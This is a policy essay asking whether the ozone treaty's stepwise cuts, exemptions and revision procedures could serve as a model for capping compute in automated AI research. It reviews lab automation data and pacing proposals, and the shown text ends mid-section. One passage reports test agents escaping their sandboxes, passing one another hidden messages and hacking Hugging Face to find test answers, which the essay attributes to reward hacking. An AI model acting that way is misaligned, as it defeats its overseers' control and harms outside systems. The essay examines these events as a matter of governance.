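# Phased Limits with Exemptions for Automated AI Research: What the Ozone Treaty Can and Cannot Teach

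## Automated AI research and the calls to slow it

In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering on new AI models, and people supervise less and less of it. At the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), people still set the priorities but now give much of the daily work to agents, which are models that can run programs, use other software and work for hours without a new instruction. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, lists writing code, fixing research infrastructure and running experiments among the agents' tasks.

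A more capable model can do more AI research, and that research can yield a more capable model. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In 2026 many of the executives and scientists who run this research began to ask publicly for ways to slow it.

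### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answers more probable. The resulting model can continue a text on almost any subject but is not yet good at working through a long problem.

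Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. At this stage models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer and to use tools. Finally, the company tests the model and starts using it, often giving it to its own researchers before customers. A model can therefore speed up work on its successor without being sold.

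*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat one simple optimization step on a vast scale, and the results of large training runs sometimes surprise them. The essay also treats compute (computing power, measured in chip-hours or number of operations) as the main driver of progress. Every stage of building a model uses compute, and so does research, because testing an idea usually means training a model with it and comparing results. According to Pachocki, even new algorithms tend to come from those with more compute. If so, limiting compute would also limit new ideas.

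Compute also moves easily from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### What AI does in the laboratory

The evidence is strongest for coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of newly merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their value.

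AI models have improved just as fast at running experiments toward a fixed goal. With each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute figures.

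Choosing what to try next is harder to automate and harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the AI or the researcher proposed the better next step. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent.

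A longer project had a similar limit. Agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

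OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

All of these numbers come from companies that sell the models. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR made an outside estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year and that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence, and was about two weeks from a stock market listing when the study appeared.

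### From coding help to a model that builds its successor

Some writers keep the term recursive self-improvement for the case in which no human takes part. Others apply it to what the laboratories are doing already. It is easier to think of a range, and Anthropic has described its own path along it roughly as follows:

- From 2023 to 2025, people asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their own files.
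- From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files.
- By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents.
- At some future date, agents might design and train the next model unaided, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

OpenAI places itself between the last two. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which, unlike the intern, could set its own questions (Fortune, 2026). *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had already largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims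 to have achieved full self-improvement. Anthropic calls it "not inevitable", and OpenAI admits that it does not know how to get there safely.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a first estimate of how much faster research would go if most of it were automated. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI made 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole would go only about 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not push the overall speedup past ten while people did the remaining tenth at their old pace. Anthropic met this limit in practice when agents produced more code and human review of the code became the bottleneck.

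Bottlenecks of this sort are one reason to doubt a runaway. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff. Specialists at a July 2025 workshop did not agree on how far the automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a summary of the workshop by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. But the case for slowing down does not depend on the most extreme of these possibilities, because even a fivefold speedup with people still in charge would leave them a fifth of the time to test each advance.

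### Why slowing became a mainstream request

Until 2026, most of those campaigning for slower AI were academics, skeptics of the technology and local opponents of data centers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost two decades. In June, the company called for the world to have the option of a coordinated pause, and the incident at OpenAI followed.

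In July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with some safeguards reduced, agents got out of the isolated virtual computers meant to contain them. They left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behavior largely to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 20, OpenAI connected the break-in to its tests, and it said so publicly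 the next day. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

None of these agents was building a successor, so the incident is poor evidence about how fast the loop will run, but it is much better evidence about control. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about that discovery. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), AI researcher David Krueger connects the incident to automated AI research, saying it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to systems that are not clearly aligned, meaning that they may not pursue what their developers intend.

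On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that AI capabilities might soon accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. Their one request was that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

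The list held 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir saved (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, later reported 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. A tally on the first evening showed 546 names from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). The signatories were a small minority of employees, though a great many were senior. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

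The signatories asked no company to slow down. Their text contains no ceiling, no date, and no test for when to use the tools, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording understates a danger to civilization. Zvi shares some of that complaint but thinks the text had to be vague to get so many signatures, which seems right.

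The request spread anyway. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on the laboratories to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying restraint. All of these proposals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might be safer if all slowed down, but each does better for itself by racing, whatever the others do.

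### Pause, ban, phase-down and pacing

Participants in this debate often use several words for restraint interchangeably. A pause stops a particular activity for a limited time. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A ban has no end date, although its supporters may name a condition for lifting it. The institute's 2025 statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

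A phase-down lowers the permitted amount of something in steps, measured against a past level, and stops above zero. If the steps reach zero, it is a phase-out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses both. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes how the treaty's parties are phasing out ozone-depleting substances and phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of those substances but turned out to warm the climate.

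Pacing is the loosest of the four terms because it names an aim rather than a particular rule. Pacing AI means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability arrives, without necessarily stopping work. Amodei, who thought a pause made little sense in 2023, now argues for pacing and insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training". Pacing could take the form of a short pause, a required delay between models, or a phase-down of the compute that companies use to make models more capable.

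The last of these options leads people to the ozone treaty. All 198 parties have ratified it and agreed to phase out around 100 substances, according to *World Ozone Day*, from the German development research institute IDOS. They cut production in steps, exempted uses that society could not yet do without, and revised the schedules as the science changed. A 1985 convention had first committed states to cooperate on ozone before any had to make cuts, much as the 2026 signatories propose to begin with preparation. Small island states and Pakistan have since called for a similar treaty on fossil fuels, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* draws on the ozone treaty to address digital threats. No AI rule copied from the ozone treaty is in force. Its appeal is mostly political, since a company or state that can give things up gradually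 and keep what it most needs has less reason to refuse than one that must stop at once. Could stepwise limits with exemptions make restraint on automated AI research politically possible in the same way, and where does the comparison fail?

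## How the ozone treaty tightened, exempted and revised its controls

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that release chlorine or bromine in the stratosphere. Both elements destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. At first it required them only to halve their use of five CFCs and to stop increasing their use of three halons, which are chemicals for putting out fires. The parties later agreed on most of the cuts that made the treaty famous, using procedures included in the 1987 text.

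### The controlled quantity

Each country must keep both its production and its consumption below the limits. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), defines production as the amount of a chemical that a country makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Recycled chemicals do not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 30 and exports 50 has consumed 80, even if all 80 are still in a warehouse.

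Under these definitions, governments could work from the records of chemical plants and customs offices, so they did not have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. But the controlled figure did not match the actual harm. A refrigerator filled in 1985 could still leak CFCs after its owner's country had reported zero consumption.

Some chemicals destroy far more ozone per tonne than others. Each one therefore has an ozone-depletion potential, a weight relative to CFC-11, whose weight is 1.0. CFC-12 also has a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, CFC-115 has 0.6, and halon-1301 has 10. For each group of chemicals, a country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its weight and adds up the results:

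weighted total = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its weight)

Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in the baseline year, the past year against which the parties measure cuts. Its weighted total was 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 tonnes. A 50 percent cut leaves it an allowance of 70 weighted tonnes. It can use 70 tonnes of CFC-12, 87.5 tonnes of CFC-113, or any mix with a weighted total of 70 tonnes.

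The limit thus applies to a group of chemicals as a whole, so each country can start with whichever uses are cheapest to give up. But CFCs and halons belong to different groups, so a country cannot use extra cuts in CFCs to offset excess halons. Two countries may trade production allowances within a group, provided that their combined production stays within their combined limit.

The baseline year for the original CFCs and halons is 1986, the year before the treaty was signed, so producers could not raise their future allowances by making more once the treaty existed. The negotiators allowed one exception. Some countries could add to their baselines the output of plants that were already under construction or under contract when the treaty was signed, if national legislation had provided for those plants before 1987. The parties chose later baselines for chemicals they added later.

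### From a 50 percent cut to zero

The treaty's permanent office, the Ozone Secretariat of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), preserves the original schedule in *Article 2*. The schedule limited CFCs in three steps. Countries had to hold production and consumption at or below 1986 levels from July 1989, at or below 80 percent of those levels from July 1993, and at or below 50 percent from July 1998. The last step would lapse if two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. The schedule required only a freeze for halons, starting in 1992.

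The parties rewrote this schedule twice before the 50 percent step was due. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the decision from their London meeting in June 1990, which turned the CFC cut into a complete phase-out by 2000. At Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the phase-out date forward from 2000 to 1996. The table shows the limit for a developed country under each version, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

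| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In 1996, the country in the earlier example could have used 112 weighted tonnes under the Montreal schedule and 70 under the London schedule. Under the Copenhagen schedule, it could use none, apart from exemptions.

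In London, the parties dropped the 20 percent cut planned for 1993, so the new limit was looser than the old one for a while. In exchange, they agreed to much deeper cuts from 1995 onward. They also promised to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", so companies knew in 1990 that the dates might move earlier.

By 1992 the parties had two reasons to speed up the phase-out. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records Robert Watson, who chaired the treaty's expert panels, telling the meeting that ozone loss was significantly more serious than in 1990. Even if every country kept to the London schedule, he said, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3.5 parts per billion to more than 4 around 2000. He also reported that the phase-out was running about three years ahead of schedule and that eliminating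 the chemicals was costing much less than experts had estimated in 1989. The panels judged that countries could end CFC use between 1995 and 1997. Two days after the meeting, a British minister told Parliament that the parties had agreed to cut CFCs by 75 percent by 1994 and end them by 1996 (Hansard, 1992).

So the parties picked a date within the range the panels had already called feasible, when producers had already cut more than the existing limits required. The CFC schedule is good evidence that a treaty can start weak and tighten quickly, but weaker evidence that a schedule can force cuts nobody yet knows how to make.

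### Later schedules

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, took over many of the jobs of CFCs. They also destroy ozone, but much less of it: HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055. A freeze at past levels would have left countries with too little HCFC to replace their CFCs. The parties therefore at first set each developed country's cap at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 percent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in weighted tonnes. In 1995 they lowered the percentage to 2.8, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

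The cap allowed a large amount of HCFCs, even though it sounds small. A country that used 1,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 20 of HCFCs in 1989 would have a cap of 28 + 20 = 48 weighted tonnes. If HCFC-22 were the only HCFC it used, it could use 48 ÷ 0.055, or about 870 actual tonnes.

From there the cap fell to 65 percent in 2004, 25 percent in 2010, 10 percent in 2015 and zero in 2020. Until 2030, developed countries may still use up to 0.5 percent of the original cap to service old refrigeration, air-conditioning and fire-protection equipment, to clean parts in rocket engine manufacturing, and to make medical sprays for burns. An earlier version of the article, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, allowed the same 0.5 percent but did not limit it to particular uses. Developing countries follow about ten years later.

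Methyl bromide was harder to control because farmers depended on it to kill pests in the soil and had no single replacement. Watson told the Copenhagen meeting that it might account for 5 to 10 percent of the ozone lost over the previous 10 to 20 years. The working group that prepared the meeting had not been able to agree whether to phase it out, freeze it, or wait for more research. The parties began with a freeze at the 1991 level from 1995. They later required developed countries to cut by 25 percent in 1999, 50 percent in 2001 and 70 percent in 2003, and to stop in 2005 except for critical uses.

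The most recent schedule, set by the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. Because HFCs do not destroy ozone, the parties replaced the ozone weights with each HFC's global warming potential, the warming it causes over 100 years compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so a manufacturer that switches from HFC-134a to HFC-32 can use about twice as much under the same limit.

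For most developed countries, the HFC baseline is average HFC use in 2011 to 2013 plus 15 percent of the HCFC baseline. The limit was 90 percent of that sum from 2019 and has been 60 percent since 2024. It will fall to 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2034 and 15 percent in 2036, where it will stay. Developing countries have two later schedules, which end at 20 percent in 2045 or 15 percent in 2047. Their baselines use the years 2020 to 2022 or 2024 to 2026, all after the agreement. These countries could therefore increase their HFC use first, and they had a reason to, since using more in those years meant a higher allowance afterward.

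### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the controls by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the rules for chemicals already on the treaty's lists by altering a chemical's weight, deepening a cut or moving a date. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding new chemicals. Between 1990 and 2018 the parties made seven rounds of adjustments and five amendments.

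A proposed adjustment must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds instead had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the countries that used most of the chemicals could together block any change. Under the present rule, either the developing countries or the developed countries can block a change as a group.

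Once adopted, an adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN office that keeps the official text, sends out the decision, unless the parties choose another date. The London adjustments of June 29, 1990 took effect on March 7, 1991. Those adopted on December 7, 1995 took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the UN notice *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Both sets took about eight months. Because proposals also need six months' notice before the meeting, the shortest realistic path from a formal proposal to a binding change is a little over a year.

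An amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting also produced one, which brought further CFCs and two industrial solvents under control. The new CFC dates became binding within the year, but the amendment missed its planned starting date because too few states had ratified it in time. The acting president complained about this at Copenhagen, more than two years after the London meeting.

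When governments joined the treaty, they accepted that they could be outvoted on adjustments. The treaty does not permit reservations, so a state could not ratify it and opt out of this rule. Once a party has been under the CFC controls for four years, it can give a year's notice and leave if it finds an adjustment intolerable. Any party may also adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires. An AI agreement with the same power of revision would need states to agree in advance that they could be outvoted, though only on the size and timing of limits they had already accepted in principle.

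### What the expert panels supply

The parties must base adjustments on expert assessments. They must review the controls at least every four years, and at least a year before each review they convene panels of specialists, who have a year to report. The Scientific Assessment Panel examines how much ozone has been lost, which chemicals are responsible, and how much loss different schedules would prevent. Another panel studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines practical questions such as which substitutes work, what they cost, and how soon an industry could switch.

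Watson's presentation in 1992 shows why the parties needed both science and engineering. They would have known from the atmospheric findings alone that faster cuts were desirable, but not whether hospitals and food companies could manage without the chemicals. The panels only advise the parties, who can choose a slower schedule than the science alone would support.

A scientific assessment takes a long time to prepare. For the 2026 edition, a timetable from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, set second drafts for January and outside review for late April. Authors could cite only papers accepted by June 1. The panel met in Geneva in July to review the executive summary, and the full report is due on December 31. This thorough procedure suits a problem in which the important quantities change over years.

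### Exemptions and their tests

A phase-out to zero needs some provision for uses that nobody can yet replace. When the parties agreed in London to end halon production, they made an exception for essential uses without adequate alternatives, but they did not define "essential". They supplied the definition at Copenhagen. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use qualifies only if it passes both parts of a test:

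- It is necessary for health or safety, or is "critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life.
- No alternative is available that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

A vital use does not qualify if a good substitute exists. A use that does qualify can get newly made chemicals only if the user has taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount needed and the emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. The panel's later reports must also consider which approved uses should no longer qualify.

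The parties wrote a different test for methyl bromide in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use is "critical" if going without the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative suits the crop and the local circumstances. This test is easier to meet, since a strawberry grower who could hardly claim that society would stop functioning without fumigated soil might well show that the strawberry market would suffer.

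The decision also leaves it to the government making the request to judge market disruption. The parties asked the technology panel to judge the alternatives, the efforts to reduce use and the existing stocks, but not the disruption. However, they also required developed countries to show that they have research programs under way to develop and introduce substitutes, which the essential-use test does not require. In a later decision, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, they described these exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations".

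The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in response to an emergency if it notifies the Secretariat. After the use, the Secretariat and the technology panel check it against the critical-use test and report to the next meeting of the parties.

Other uses need no request. The parties have granted a general exemption for laboratory and analytical work, provided that suppliers sell the chemicals at high purity and in small, labeled containers. The definition of production excludes feedstock, so the limits do not apply to it. The calculation also leaves out methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, which means fumigating goods so that pests do not travel with them. Countries must report how much they use for feedstock and quarantine, but there is no ceiling on either.

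| Exemption | Approval | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Essential use | Parties decide after panel review | Amount the parties approve |
| Critical use of methyl bromide | Parties decide after panel review | Amount the parties approve |
| Emergency use of methyl bromide | Notice first, review afterward | 20 tonnes |
| Laboratory and analytical use | General permission | None, but conditions on purity and packaging |
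| Feedstock | None needed | None |
| Quarantine and pre-shipment | None needed | None |

A government that wants an exemption for an essential or critical use has to return with new evidence when its permission runs out, and the permitted amount can shrink each time. A use that the treaty's definitions exclude from the controls continues until somebody persuades the parties to change the rule. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exclusion for feedstocks was based on the assumption that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals would escape. Actual emissions have been larger than expected.

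### One request, from nomination to national rule

A government starts the process by sending a nomination to the Ozone Secretariat. For essential uses other than halons, the nomination is due at least nine months before the meeting that will decide on it, and the technology panel's report is due at least three months before. To help governments prepare, the parties asked the panel for a handbook with instructions, copies of past nominations and summaries of its recommendations, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

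On December 15, 2006, for example, the US government asked for permission to use methyl bromide in 2009. The request covered 15 crops or uses, including tomatoes, strawberries, peppers, replanted orchards and the treatment of harvested food. The amount requested was 19.5 percent of the country's 1991 baseline, according to *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, a US government page. This was the fifth such request, and it was smaller than earlier ones because some alternatives had reached the market.

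The request then went to the technology panel. Under the critical-use test, its specialists had to assess whether each group of growers lacked a feasible alternative, whether they were using as little as they could, and whether existing stocks were sufficient. They had to consider each use separately because a method that works for peppers in one climate may fail for orchards in another.

In September 2007 the parties met in Montreal and set critical-use exemptions for 2008 and 2009 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/9*. As a condition, governments that license the chemical are to request measures to limit emissions where feasible, such as covering the soil with nearly gas-tight film or injecting the chemical deep underground. The following year the parties added to the 2009 amounts and set some for 2010 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/5*.

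The permission still had to become national law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not issue the rule authorizing critical uses for 2009 until April of that year, more than two years after the request. Governments had to predict what their farmers would need long before planting, and a substitute that arrived in the meantime could make the prediction wrong.

Approval is not always final either. The parties once granted European and American requests for CFCs only "subject to a second review", according to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat document. The committee that reviewed the requests was also concerned about unreported CFC stockpiles from before 1996, which users should have drawn on earlier.

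### Results for chemicals and for the ozone layer

The parties have phased out almost 99 percent of the banned ozone-destroying chemicals, according to UNEP (2022). UNEP cited that year's scientific assessment, the most recent to be published in full.

The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment projects that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, told the Copenhagen meeting that the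 world would suffer for decades because 14 years had passed between the discovery of the problem, which he dated to 1973, and the signing of the treaty.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success, and the steady decline in chlorine and bromine is a better one. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). At its worst that year, the Antarctic atmosphere was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990 to 2010. But in September 2026 the hole grew to 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the larger loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

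HFC limits are newer, and only early results are available. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that carrying out the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Most of that benefit depends on cuts that countries have yet to make.

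## The case for a falling cap on computing power for AI research

The ozone treaty limits tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals because governments can count them, and some AI researchers want to limit compute for the same reason. An auditor can count the chip-hours a company uses on a line of research but can't measure how dangerous that research is. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls such rules input limits. Leicht says they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. The idea also appeals to people outside AI safety circles. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers.

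### Why the target is research compute

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues against limiting only the largest training runs, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms while those runs were on hold. The unused improvements would build up into a "software overhang" and produce a burst of progress once a large run went ahead. In the meantime, China could steal them.

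*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10 percent of a company's research compute, so a limit on that run would leave most of the research unrestricted. It proposes a hard cap on all research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop against evasion.

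A cap is worth having only if research slows when it loses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli uses it to recheck METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute, since they have more ideas to test. Once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share drops below half.

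By Greenblatt's formula, a company that cut its research compute from 64 units to 15 and kept the same researchers would progress at about 52 percent of its old speed. The loss would be larger where agents do the research, because agents also run on the capped compute. If agents did all of it, labor would shrink along with compute, and speed would fall to about 23 percent. A compute cap would therefore slow research more as research became more automated, which is a point in its favor.

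### The AI Futures Project's cap

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first publish how they use their compute, with an outside auditor checking the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. The paper illustrates this shift with an example company.

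| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research here includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the internal agents that help with either. It also includes work that advances both safety and capabilities, and customer traffic that the company later uses for training. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore put the capabilities total at 66 percent before the move and 20 percent after it. They suggest a new disclosure every two weeks.

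Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a tighter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

A year seems a small return on a cut of more than three-quarters. The main reason is that total compute keeps growing, as a model by the economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes clear. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Suppose the climb from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would take *T* months at full speed. With a smaller share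 for research it takes *t* months, where

2^(*t*/12) = 1 + (2^(*T*/12) − 1) / *m*

and *m* is the square root of the new share divided by the old one. If a company halves the share, an 18-month climb takes 22.1 months. Without any growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

With a cut from 64 to 15 percent, the same formula gives a climb of about 27 months, or nine months of delay. A longer climb would be delayed more, but never by more than about 12.6 months, the time total compute takes to grow enough to offset the smaller share. Larsen and Dean's one-year delay is therefore close to the maximum under Gan's assumptions. It would be easier to reach if compute grew more slowly, and harder if the climb were already well under way when the cap began. Any such figure also depends on companies obeying the cap and having no hidden compute.

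### Minimum shares and a ceiling on risk

The November plan grew out of a looser set of ideas. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) listed four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers.

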